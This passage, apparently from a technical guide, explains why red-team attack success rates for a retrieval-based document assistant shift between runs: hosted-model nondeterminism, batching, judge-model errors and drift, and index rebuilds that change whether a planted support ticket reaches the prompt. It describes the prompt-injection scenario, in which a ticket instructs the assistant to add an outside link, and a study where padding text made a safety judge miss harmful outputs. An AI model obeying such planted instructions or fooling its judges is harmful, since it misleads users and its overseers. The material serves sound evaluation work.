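Safeguards outside the model can have a large effect on ASR. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, an input filter, a hardened system prompt and an output monitor together cut ASR from 71.4% to 11.3%. Adjusting one provider's filter would normally have a much smaller effect, but even a small effect could explain the assistant's rise from 6% to 9%. The international network's guide therefore recommends recording whether safeguards were on. With a hosted model, the team may know only that the provider's default filters were active.

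### The same request on two days

In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) measured how much hosted models vary when nobody changes the request. The October tests covered 14 commercial deployments, where a deployment is a model reached through a particular route, such as the developer's own interface or a cloud platform. Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes.

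The 70 prompts came from public US documents about blood glucose meters. Each asked whether the documents met one requirement, and the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", with a comment and quotations. Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two consecutive days, as byte-identical requests, and asked for temperature 0 and a fixed random seed wherever the deployment accepted them.

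All fourteen deployments returned different output for at least one prompt when it was repeated. Twelve changed a label, ten of them within a single day and two only between days. One prompt asked whether a study had used at least two meters and taken ten measurements at each glucose level. In five identical requests on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

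The table shows how many of the 70 prompts varied within each deployment's first day. The cloud platforms were Azure for OpenAI's models, Amazon Bedrock for Anthropic's and Agent Platform for Google's.

| Model | Label varied, developer's interface | Label varied, cloud platform | Output varied, developer's interface | Output varied, cloud platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 18 | 70 | 70 |
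| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 14 | 70 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 0 | 31 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 1 | 52 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 14 | 11 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the one model whose repeatability clearly differed by route. With the same version and settings, its full output varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's interface but on only 2 through Amazon Bedrock. Its labels varied on 4 prompts through Anthropic's interface and none through Bedrock, a difference small enough to be chance. A team that moved its assistant from one route to the other could see its results become more or less repeatable, even though the recorded model name stayed the same.

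Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels changed only between days. Within each route, all five runs of a prompt on the same day gave the same label. On the second day, the label changed for one prompt through one route and for two prompts through the other. Suzuki could observe the deployments only as a customer, so the cause is unknown. A team that ran all its repeats in one afternoon would have concluded that the labels were stable.

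A zero in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because five identical answers to a prompt are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 45% that any one run would differ.

Suzuki's experiment tested document assessment, and none of the prompts contained an attack. Many of the questions were close calls, where a slight difference could change the answer. An attack that the assistant resists by a wide margin may receive the same label every time.

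### Temperature, reasoning effort and output limits

Higher temperatures make results less repeatable, but they don't necessarily raise ASR. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests on four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed between runs on 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and on 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Yet full compliance was least common at 1.0, perhaps because the answers became less coherent.

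If a suite counts a case as failed when any of several attempts succeeds, more variation between attempts can raise the attack success rate (ASR) even if the average attempt is no more successful.

Larsen found label changes at temperature 0, while Zhou and colleagues found no newly unsafe requests. This may be because Larsen used three labels instead of two, so labels could change in more ways, and included more borderline requests. Of Larsen's 876 requests, 112 concerned copyright, and nearly 90% of those got the same label in fewer than 16 of 20 runs. The set that Zhou and colleagues used has no copyright category. ASR will therefore probably be noisier on a corpus full of borderline cases than on one in which most attacks clearly fail.

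Many current models no longer let users set the temperature. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. In Suzuki's experiment, eight deployments rejected temperature 0, and Google's four deployments accepted the value but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, on both of its routes. A rejected setting is easy to notice because the request returns an error. An ignored setting is harder to catch, since the March record could list "temperature: 0.2" for a model that ran at a different value.

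Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate text a model writes before its answer. More reasoning might help the assistant detect that a command came from a support ticket, but Gringras cites research in which longer chains of reasoning reduced safety across 13 models. A team that never set the effort is using the provider's default, which can change.

Less reasoning doesn't make the answers more repeatable either. Suzuki retested the eight deployments that allow reduced reasoning, using the lowest reasoning setting for each, and the number of prompts whose label varied rose in seven. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's interface, it rose from 14 to 42 of the 70 prompts.

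Reasoning can also use up the output limit, because some interfaces count reasoning tokens toward it. At its default setting, GPT-6 Luna used about 85% of its output tokens for reasoning when run through OpenAI's interface. If the assistant's 800-token limit includes reasoning, little may remain for the answer, and raising the reasoning effort could lower ASR by cutting answers short.

In 53 of 1,400 calls with reasoning off, GPT-6 Luna reached a limit of 16,384 tokens without giving a usable answer. A red-team suite should report such cases as missing results rather than as resisted attacks.

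### Why batching changes the output

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to identical requests, partly because servers group requests that arrive together and run them through the graphics processor as a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds up long lists of numbers.

The order of additions matters because computers round after each one. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. At temperature 0, the model picks the token with the highest score. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks, and every later token depends on that choice. On a shared service, other requests in the batch may come from other customers, so the team cannot control or record them.

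Suzuki tested the effect on a server running Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Eight programs sent the same 70 prompts at the same time, for five runs each. With batch-invariant serving, which makes each request's calculations independent of the rest of the batch, all 350 outputs were identical. With it turned off and everything else the same, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied on 5.

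The repeatable version took 65.9 minutes instead of 55.9, or 18% longer. Qwen3-32B, another open model, showed the same pattern, but Suzuki couldn't run the newer Qwen3.8-27B in batch-invariant mode.

If attack cases varied as often as those labels did, about 14 of the assistant's 200 cases could change label between runs. That is more than the six extra failures in April, although the changes would partly cancel out. This is only a rough guess, because these prompts were document assessments, not attacks.

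Batching may explain some of the variation in the commercial deployments, but Suzuki couldn't test that from outside. Most of those deployments also sampled words at random because they didn't accept a temperature setting of 0. Suzuki works for a company that sells a reproducible document-assessment system built around this kind of server, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Pinning a hosted model

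To pin a hosted model, the team requests a fixed model ID through one route and sends the same text and settings every time. The assistant's part of the March record would then include these lines:

```yaml
assistant:
  model_requested: vendor-model-2026-02-11
  model_returned: vendor-model-2026-02-11
  route: vendor's own API, US region
  provider_filters: default, on
  temperature: 0.2            # accepted by the model
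  reasoning_effort: medium    # provider's default
  max_output_tokens: 800      # 3 answers reached it
```

If these lines and the final text match in two runs, the team can rule out its own edits to the prompt and settings, and a switched alias is unlikely. The answers may still differ, and the team can't rule out a new filter or a change to the provider's servers. Suzuki notes that customers can detect a silent change to such a model only statistically, so a red team has to repeat the unchanged test to learn how much its results normally vary. Saving each response's headers, time and token counts, as Suzuki did, may also help show when a change began, even if it doesn't reveal what changed.

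Running an open model with batch-invariant serving gives the team much more control, but only if the assistant uses that model too. Otherwise the test results are repeatable but apply to a system that employees don't use.

A pinned model version is available only until the provider retires it, so the team has to run any comparison it expects to need, such as April's prompt on March's model, before then.

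## Judge models and scoring criteria

A judge model has the same weaknesses as the model it judges. Its name may be an alias, its answers may vary between identical calls, and its provider will eventually retire it. But a change in the judge only affects the score and, unlike a change in the assistant, can't make employees more or less safe.

### The parts of a judge

At least seven parts of a judge determine the label, and a change to any of them can alter the attack success rate (ASR), but people often describe a judge by its model name alone.

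| Part | Example | A change that could move ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | `judge-model-2025-11-04` | The provider retires it and the team switches to a newer one |
| Prompt | A template with slots for the question and the answer | Someone adds a slot for the retrieved passages |
| Criteria | "The attack succeeds if the answer contains the link" | Someone adds a sentence about partial success |
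| Examples | Six labeled answers in the prompt | Someone swaps a borderline example for an easy one |
| Threshold | A score of 3 or more out of 5 is a success | The team raises it to 4 |
| Output parser | Code that reads the last number in the judge's reply | A new judge model writes "4/5", and the code reads 5 |
| Rule for ties and unreadable replies | Retry once, then count the result as missing | New code counts unreadable replies as resisted attacks |

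Prompt hashes in the run record reveal edits to the prompt, but the parser and the rule for unreadable replies are ordinary code and easy to overlook. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade student essays. Some replies gave scores that weren't on the scale, such as 100 when only multiples of 40 were valid. A rule fixed in advance changed each to the nearest valid score, or the lower one if it fell halfway between two, so 100 became 80. Sunkavalli also kept the original replies, so others can apply a different rule.

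Some judges can't reply at all because a content filter blocks them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, ran about 11,700 attacks on six models that accept images as well as text. In 38 of 6,900 multi-turn runs, the filter blocked the judge and no backup label was available, so the researchers excluded those runs and reported how many there were. That is only 0.55%, but the exclusions were concentrated in the most extreme categories of harm. Counting them as resisted could have hidden the worst successes. (When people read 30 blocked outputs from a separate validation sample, all 30 turned out to be refusals.)

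### One answer, two labels

Suppose an employee asks about refunds and the planted ticket reaches the prompt. The assistant answers correctly, then adds that one support ticket contains an instruction to include a link, quotes the link, and suggests reporting the ticket.

This attack succeeded under the criterion "the attack succeeds if the answer contains the link", which is reasonable because many chat windows make any web address clickable. Another team might write "the attack succeeds if the answer encourages the reader to use the link". The attack failed under that criterion, which is also reasonable because the assistant noticed the attack and warned the employee.

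If six of the 200 answers look like this, the choice of criterion moves ASR by three points, as much as the rise from March to April. The choice could even reverse a trend, because a newer model that reports more of the attacks it detects would score worse under the first criterion, even if fewer employees ended up on the outside site.

Wang and colleagues use a judge that assigns each answer one of five labels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or no usable response. They report a "hard" attack success rate (ASR), which counts only full compliance, and a "soft" ASR, which also counts partial compliance. For one attack that escalates gradually over several messages, Gemini 3 Flash had a hard ASR of 27% and a soft ASR of 83%, based on the same outputs and the same judge.

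People disagree about these boundaries too. When two people labeled the same 50 outputs for Wang and colleagues, their agreement on which ones fully complied had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

A judge model can assign the wrong label even when the criterion is clear. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed example from its tests. A coding assistant refused to reveal a secret key but mentioned the confidential rule that forbade it. The criterion was that the assistant must not quote or paraphrase its system prompt. The judge wrongly marked the criterion as met because the assistant had kept the key secret.

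Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of their collected criteria for being ambiguous or impossible to check, such as one that required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. For a borderline answer like the quoted link, the team should agree on its label, write that label into the criteria and add the answer to the judge's examples.

### How judge errors distort the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The detection rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes. The false-alarm rate is the share of resisted attacks that it wrongly labels as successes. Together with the true ASR, they give the rate that the suite will report on average:

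observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the true ASR is 5%, so that 10 of the 200 attacks succeed and 190 fail:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 90% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 5% |
| Real successes found, of 10 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| False alarms, of 190 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Observed ASR | 6.4% | 9.5% |

Judge B catches more of the real successes, but half of the successes it reports are false. When most attacks fail, even a low false-alarm rate can add a lot to ASR. Replacing judge A with judge B would raise the observed ASR by about three points even if the assistant did not change, roughly the same as the rise from March to April.

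If the team knows both error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For judge A this gives (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

The correction can be unreliable because the team estimates the error rates from a limited number of human labels. Suppose people check 100 resisted attacks and find two false alarms. The estimated false alarm rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 7%. With an observed rate of 6.4%, the corrected ASR could then be anywhere from zero to about 7%, where zero replaces the negative number the formula gives at the top of the interval. With 1,000 checked outputs and 20 false alarms, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%. The range widens as the judge's false alarm rate approaches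 the rate at which it correctly detects successful attacks, and if the two are equal the formula divides by zero.

The correction also applies only to the total. It can't identify which of the 13 or so reported successes are false, so it doesn't help an engineer who wants a list of regressions.

A judge's errors affect the measured change in ASR less than the measured level. If the same judge scores both months and its error rates stay constant, its false alarms largely cancel out when one month's ASR is subtracted from the other's. A true rise from 5% to 8% is measured as 2.6 points with judge A and 2.7 with judge B. It's therefore better to keep a mediocre judge for tracking changes than to switch to a better one halfway through.

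### Two judges on the same outputs

Two judges can agree on most outputs and still produce very different attack success rates. To choose the judge for their study, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 label the same 190 conversation turns, with the same prompt and at temperature 0. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the turns, but GPT-4o labeled 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%.

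Those percentages correspond to 23 turns and 9 turns. The judges disagreed on about 31 turns, and 14 of those disagreements were about whether the attack had fully succeeded. In all 14, GPT-4o counted a full success and GPT-5.2 did not. If those 14 had split evenly in each direction, the two rates would have been identical. A team comparing judges should therefore count the disagreements in each direction.

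Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o as the judge because it was stricter, and because GPT-4o also wrote the attacks and was one of the models under attack. GPT-5.2 still labeled too many attacks as successful. Human labelers agreed with only 58% of its "compliance" labels.

### When the judge's accuracy changes

The correction formula assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same between runs. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that the style of the output alone can change those rates. They took 100 model outputs, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labeled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and their labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time.

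The story style made three of the four judges miss more harmful outputs:

| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage is based on only 50 outputs, so one output changes it by two points. The 24-point rise for the HarmBench judge is still large enough to take seriously.

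A developer who rewords the assistant's system prompt to sound chattier could have a similar effect by accident. With a true ASR of 5%, the HarmBench judge's original error rates would give an observed ASR of 25.3%, and its error rates on stories would give 16.5%. The observed ASR would fall by almost nine points even though just as many attacks had succeeded. An attacker could also do this on purpose. When Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after each output, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful outputs.

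The false-alarm rates in that experiment are probably much higher than a normal test run would produce. Wang and colleagues also tested WildGuard on 1,175 responses to direct harmful requests. Taking their main judge's labels as correct, they counted only 2 false alarms, but most of the responses were refusals, which are easy to label. Because a judge's error rate depends on the outputs it labels, a team should measure the rate on its own outputs rather than rely on a published figure.

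*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how judges cope with different attacks and models. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 harmful requests. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people then labeled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. They judged only 1,437 of these to be harmful, which is 22%. (The paper prints 78% next to that number, apparently because someone swapped the two percentages.)

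The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 outputs, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. When the attack was just the plain request, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. Depending on the attack, one judge had a 0.48 to 0.64 chance of scoring a random harmful output above a random harmless one, while guessing would give 0.5. Combining several judges didn't help much either, because nearly all of them made the same mistake on some requests.

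The paper's title overstates the result, because judges do much better than a coin flip on the obvious refusals that make up most of a normal run. The study excluded most of those refusals, since people labeled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The result still matters because attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from flagged outputs, and judges are very bad at telling which of those are real successes.

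False alarms also accumulate when a suite counts a case as failed after any one attempt is flagged. One method in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed. Even with judge A's false-alarm rate of 2%, 25 independent attempts would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of cases (1 − 0.98²⁵). The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

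Newer judges do much better when the question is narrow. Peng and colleagues gave 18 models an output and a single yes-or-no criterion. On research reports, the best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases) of 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for human annotators. On transcripts of coding agents, the best model scored 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. These were mostly ordinary research and coding tasks, so the figures may not hold for outputs that an attack has distorted. Still, they suggest asking the judge one specific question at a time, such as whether the answer gives the wrong refund period, instead of asking whether the answer is harmful. Peng and colleagues also found that weaker judges were more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, which is another reason to use a strong one.

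### Detecting a change in the judge

To detect judge drift, a team can keep a fixed set of outputs with human labels, called anchors, and have the judge re-score them on a schedule. Because the stored outputs never change, any change in the judge's labels must come from the judge, not the assistant.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this idea with two monitors, one for a product's scores and one for the anchors. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs, and the monitors never attributed it to the product. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify; the monitors attributed it correctly in 110 of 120 runs. If the team re-scores the anchors too rarely, the new judge's scores can set off the product alarm before the anchors reveal the cause.

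Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. A statistical test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed, so a team that ran an independent test every week would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Li found that a common method, which repeats the test whenever a new score arrives, gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

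Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The program starts with an imaginary stake of 1, and at each re-scored anchor it bets part of the stake that the gap between the judge and the human labels has changed. If the gap hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore look after every anchor without raising the overall false-alarm rate above 5%. (The bar is higher than 20 when the program watches several criteria at once.)

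A smaller team can use something simpler, like Sunkavalli's check during the essay study. Every judge scored the same 12 essays at temperature 0 three times, at the start of data collection, between its two days, and at the end. The only change the check detected was that the provider had restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4, which made all 12 requests fail. An error message would have revealed that too, so the study doesn't show that 12 essays are enough to catch a silent change in scoring.

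Sunkavalli compared model versions as judges of 977 Brazilian exam essays. All five version changes shifted the average score, by between 19 and 133 points out of 1,000. The direction varied even within one model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave higher scores than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 gave much lower scores than both. Using 20 essays as anchors, scored by both the old and new versions, would usually have caught four of the five shifts, but catching the smallest would have taken about 100.

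Red-team suites probably need more anchors than that, because a yes-or-no label carries less information than a score out of 1,000. If a new version of the judge changes 5% of labels, the chance that at least one anchor's label changes is only 64% with 20 anchors, but over 99% with 100. Almost any judge will label an obvious refusal correctly, so the set should include plenty of successful attacks and borderline answers.

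Anchors won't reveal a problem if the assistant starts writing in a style that confuses the judge, because the judge's labels on old outputs will stay the same. People therefore also need to read new outputs. Dropbox does this for Dash, its assistant for searching and answering questions about company documents. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes labeling a sample of outputs by hand every few weeks and using the labels to adjust the judge's prompt and track drift. Dropbox's engineers also review 5–10% of the regression suite at each release, which would be 10 to 20 of the document assistant's 200 cases. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how often these checks found a problem, but the effort is modest.

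### Replacing a judge

When the judge model is retired, a newer version from the same family isn't necessarily a safe substitute. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), researchers replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as the judge of a set of proposals. The switch changed 59% of the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. A red-team judge with that fault might label nearly every attack as resisted, and the team could easily mistake the low ASR for a sign that the tested model is safer.

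The paper recommends an audit of about 200 calls on anchors before deployment. For the document assistant, the team should run the new judge on its human-labeled outputs first and calculate both error rates. It should then re-score the stored outputs from past releases, which is much cheaper than running the assistant again. For March, the comparison might look like this:

| | New judge: succeeded | New judge: resisted |
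| --- | --- | --- |
| Old judge: succeeded | 11 | 1 |
| Old judge: resisted | 5 | 183 |

The old judge labels 6% of the 200 answers as successes, and the new one labels 8%. Two people should read the six disputed answers without knowing which judge gave which label. If they agree with the new judge on most of the five answers that only it labeled successes, the old figure was too low. If they don't, the team should fix the new judge's criteria before using it. They should also read the 11 agreed successes and some of the 183 agreed failures, since both judges can be wrong about the same answer.

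The switch raises the comparability version, and for a few releases the team should publish results from both judges:

| Release | Old judge | New judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| April | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| May | 8.5% | 11.0% |

In this made-up example, both columns rise in April, so the new judge didn't cause the rise. Comparing the old judge's March figure with the new judge's April figure would have shown an increase of 5.5 points, almost twice the increase under the old judge alone. Sunkavalli similarly warns that if a school switched its essay grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two terms, its students' writing would seem to have become 133 points worse. Recalibrating the new version on 100 human-scored essays removed the gap on average, though any single recalibration could still be off by about 13 points.

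AI developers face the same problem in their system cards, the safety test reports they publish with new models. For the April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic replaced its grader for long conversations about suicide and self-harm with two new ones. One concern was that earlier models had sometimes been slow to refer people to crisis services. Under the new graders, Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 76% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 64%. Anthropic notes that the older models' results differ from those in previous cards because it has updated its evaluations.

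Scoring all three models with the new graders was right, because it makes the figures comparable. But the table omits the old graders' results, so readers have to search earlier cards to find out how far the scores moved. The same card has a case closer to the planted ticket. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan corrected grading errors in a benchmark of attacks hidden in content that an agent reads, and the caption warns that the numbers may differ from earlier cards. A second column with the old grading would have been more useful than the warning.

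### A card for each judge

A run record lists the judge's settings, but not the reasons to trust its labels. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for documenting a judge. They cover the criteria and how they were validated, the model's version and access date, the prompt's structure, how the final score is calculated, and plans for maintaining or retiring the judge. None directly covers unreadable replies, so a red team would have to add a question about them.

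Answering all 45 questions makes sense once, when the team first adopts a judge. For each new version of the judge, a short card with measured values may be enough:

```yaml
judge_version: 3
in_use_since: 2026-05-04
replaces: version 2           # both reported until August
detection: 46 of 50 successful attacks
false_alarms: 3 of 150 resisted attacks
known_weakness: answers that quote the link as a warning
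unreadable_replies: 2 of 200, counted as missing
last_anchor_check: 2026-05-25, 1 of 200 labels changed
```

The card gives counts instead of percentages so readers can see how few labels the error rates are based on. With 3 false alarms in 150, for example, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%.

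## Retrieval settings and document indexes

Changing a retrieval setting can affect whether an attack happens, whereas replacing the judge changes only the score. Even a routine rebuild of the document index may put the planted ticket into a prompt.

### Exposure and resistance

For cases that plant a document, the attack success rate (ASR) is the product of two rates:

ASR = chance that the planted document is retrieved × chance that the attack works once retrieved

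The first rate measures exposure and the second measures resistance. "Retrieved" here means that the attack text got as far as the prompt.

Suppose 100 of the 200 cases plant a document. The other 100 put the attack in the user's message, and four of those succeed in both months. Between March and April someone rebuilds the index:

| Planted-document cases | March | April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
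| Document retrieved | 40 | 70 |
| Attack succeeded | 8 | 14 |
| Success once retrieved | 20% | 20% |
| ASR | 8% | 14% |

The model is no weaker in April, yet ASR on these cases rises from 8% to 14%. Adding the four successful direct attacks gives 12 successes out of 200 in March and 18 out of 200 in April, so exposure alone could explain the rise from 6% to 9%.

In March the suite counted 92 of the 100 planted-document cases as resisted, but in 60 of those the model never received the attack, so its resistance wasn't tested. The team should therefore report the attack success rate both for all cases (8 of 100) and for cases where the model received the attack (8 of 40). It should include the counts because eight successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 36%. If the model receives none of the planted documents, the team should report resistance as "not measured"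 rather than perfect.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how misleading undelivered attacks can be. A program tried to insert false statements into one, two or three of the passages that a small open model received, but often found nothing it could alter. When asked to change the numbers in all three passages, it succeeded only 6% of the time. Fasolino then grouped the runs by how many passages the program had altered, and measured how often the model failed a question it had previously answered correctly. The rate was 0.4% with no altered passages, 36% with one, 54% with two and 72% with three. Fasolino had earlier published a ranking of three kinds of alteration, but withdrew it because the three had delivered different amounts of false text.

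The product-search tests by Yin and colleagues allow the same separation for attacks on retrieved documents. With keyword search and 200 queries, a fixed instruction to drop the task succeeded 82 times when the researchers held the retrieved set constant, but only 24 times when they re-indexed the attacked documents and ran the full pipeline. ASR fell entirely because fewer attacked documents reached the prompt, 31 instead of 130. Attacks that reached the prompt worked 77% of the time in the full pipeline, up from 63% with the retrieved set held constant.

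The wording of a planted document strongly affects how often it is retrieved. In *CiteShade* (2026), one set of malicious texts appeared among the top five results for 26–39% of questions, and a differently written set for 97%. With a corpus built from the first kind, most questions would not test how the model handles malicious text.

The formula assumes that an attack can't succeed unless the document is in the prompt. That holds for a link to an outside website, which the assistant is unlikely to invent, but not for a wrong refund period, which the assistant might give anyway. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a defended system gave the attacker's answer to 2 of 100 questions with no malicious passage present. The rate rose to 13% with one malicious passage among the five retrieved, 42% with two and 99% with five. The suite should therefore record how many planted passages were retrieved, not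 just whether any were.

The second rate can also move because different cases are exposed. In April, 30 more tickets got through, and they may be weaker attacks than the original 40. To check whether the model itself has changed, the team should compare results on the cases exposed in both months.

### Extraction and chunking

Before files can be searched, software has to extract plain text from them, and extraction programs differ in what they include. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers put markers into different parts of Word, PowerPoint and Excel files and checked which ones the extractors returned. They found 19 places where an extractor returned text that a person can't see, and 12 where one dropped text that a person can see. One program, markitdown, returned speaker notes and hidden slides. Two others, python-docx and unstructured,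 dropped headers, footers and footnotes. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes similar gaps in PDFs.

If the attack in a test case is hidden in speaker notes, switching extractors can expose or remove it even though the file and its hash stay the same.

Scanned pages add another source of variation because a model has to convert them to text, a step called optical character recognition (OCR). When Suzuki ran the OCR model without batch-invariant serving and processed 16 documents at once, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 documents with scanned pages and none of the 294 without them. The run record should include the versions of the extractor and OCR model, the rule that decides which pages need OCR, and a hash of each document's extracted text.

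Next, the software splits the text into chunks. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) prepared 500 questions with known answers, split the source passages into chunks of 80 to 140 tokens, and discarded chunks of 20 tokens or fewer. Before any search took place, 23 of the answers were lost with 80-token chunks and 3 with 140-token chunks.

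A planted instruction in the last line of a ticket could disappear the same way, and the case would then pass every time. A chunk boundary could also separate the instruction from the sentences about refunds that make the ticket match the question. A larger chunk size might keep them together and expose the attack. So the team should version the chunk size, the overlap between chunks, the minimum length and the rule for choosing boundaries.

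### Embedding and indexing

Changing the embedding model, which turns each chunk into a list of numbers called a vector, can change the results substantially. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced ReproRAG, a set of tests for whether a retrieval system returns the same documents twice. They searched the same 5,000 documents with three embedding models, using exact search so that only the model differed. On average, two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents for the same question. The lower figures all involve Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which is the name of a general language model. The 54% is for BGE and E5, both designed for search, so it is probably the better guide.

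Even at 54%, a new embedding model could bring many planted documents into the prompt and push many others out. The record should include the model's exact version, its numerical precision and any instruction that the software adds to the question before embedding it. In ReproRAG, changing the precision mattered much less than changing the model. It shifted the vectors only slightly, and repeated runs at the same precision gave identical vectors.

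Adding documents was the other large source of variation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues built indexes of about 7,920 documents, recorded the top 50 results for 100 questions, and then added about 1,980 more documents. On average, 80% of the original results remained in the top 50, in the same order.

That is about the expected result. A fifth of the enlarged collection was new, so new documents should take a fifth of the places if they are as relevant as old ones. Under the same assumption, a planted ticket that used to rank tenth has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of staying in the top ten, because old documents must fill all ten places. A ticket that used to rank fifth stays in more than 99% of the time. Cases near the cutoff are therefore the most likely to flip when the company adds documents, and the suite can identify them if it logs ranks.

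ReproRAG rebuilt each type of index five times from the same vectors and got identical results every time. Suzuki, however, found that rebuilds often changed the results.

Large indexes usually rely on approximate search, which follows links between similar vectors instead of comparing the question with every chunk. It's fast, but it can miss a good match, and the links depend on how the software built the index. Suzuki made several indexes from the same 4,977 chunks and vectors, and counted how many of 33 questions returned the same top six chunks in the same order as the first index:

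| How Suzuki made the new index | hnswlib | Elasticsearch vector search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same order, one chunk stream at a time | 33 | 30 |
| Reverse order | 5 | 26 |
| Several streams at once | 24–29 | 27–30 |
| Add a document, then delete it | 33 | 30 |

The two studies mostly agree about what happens when the procedure stays the same. In the ReproRAG tests, Wang, Zhao and colleagues repeated one procedure with cached vectors and fixed random seeds, and got identical results. Suzuki varied the procedure, and the hnswlib library also gave identical results when the order and the single thread stayed the same. Elasticsearch still returned different results for three questions after an identical rebuild. The ReproRAG tests used a different library, FAISS, so they don't guarantee that a company's own database will behave the same way.

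An ordinary rebuild at a company is closer to Suzuki's variations, since documents may arrive in a different order and the software may insert several at once. Insertion order can affect accuracy as well as repeatability. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), shuffling the order on one dataset raised search accuracy by 3.7 points at the shallowest search setting and 0.8 at the deepest. When Suzuki searched hnswlib at a depth of 100 or more, instead of the default 10, every rebuild gave the same results as the first. But the test should use the default depth if the assistant that employees use does.

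Keyword indexes score a document partly by how rare its words are in the whole collection, so adding one document can change the scores of all the others. After Suzuki added a document to Elasticsearch's keyword index and deleted it, the scores for all 33 questions were still different, because the software keeps deleted documents for a while and counts them. The top six results changed for only one question, but a red-team suite may plant and delete a hundred documents in each run. Restoring a saved copy of the index after each run is safer than deleting the planted documents one by one.

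The index snapshot should include a copy of the finished index as well as the documents. The record should also list the index software's version, the search depth, the insertion order and the number of shards (the parts the software splits an index into). Splitting Elasticsearch's keyword index into three shards changed the top six results for 30 of the 33 questions.

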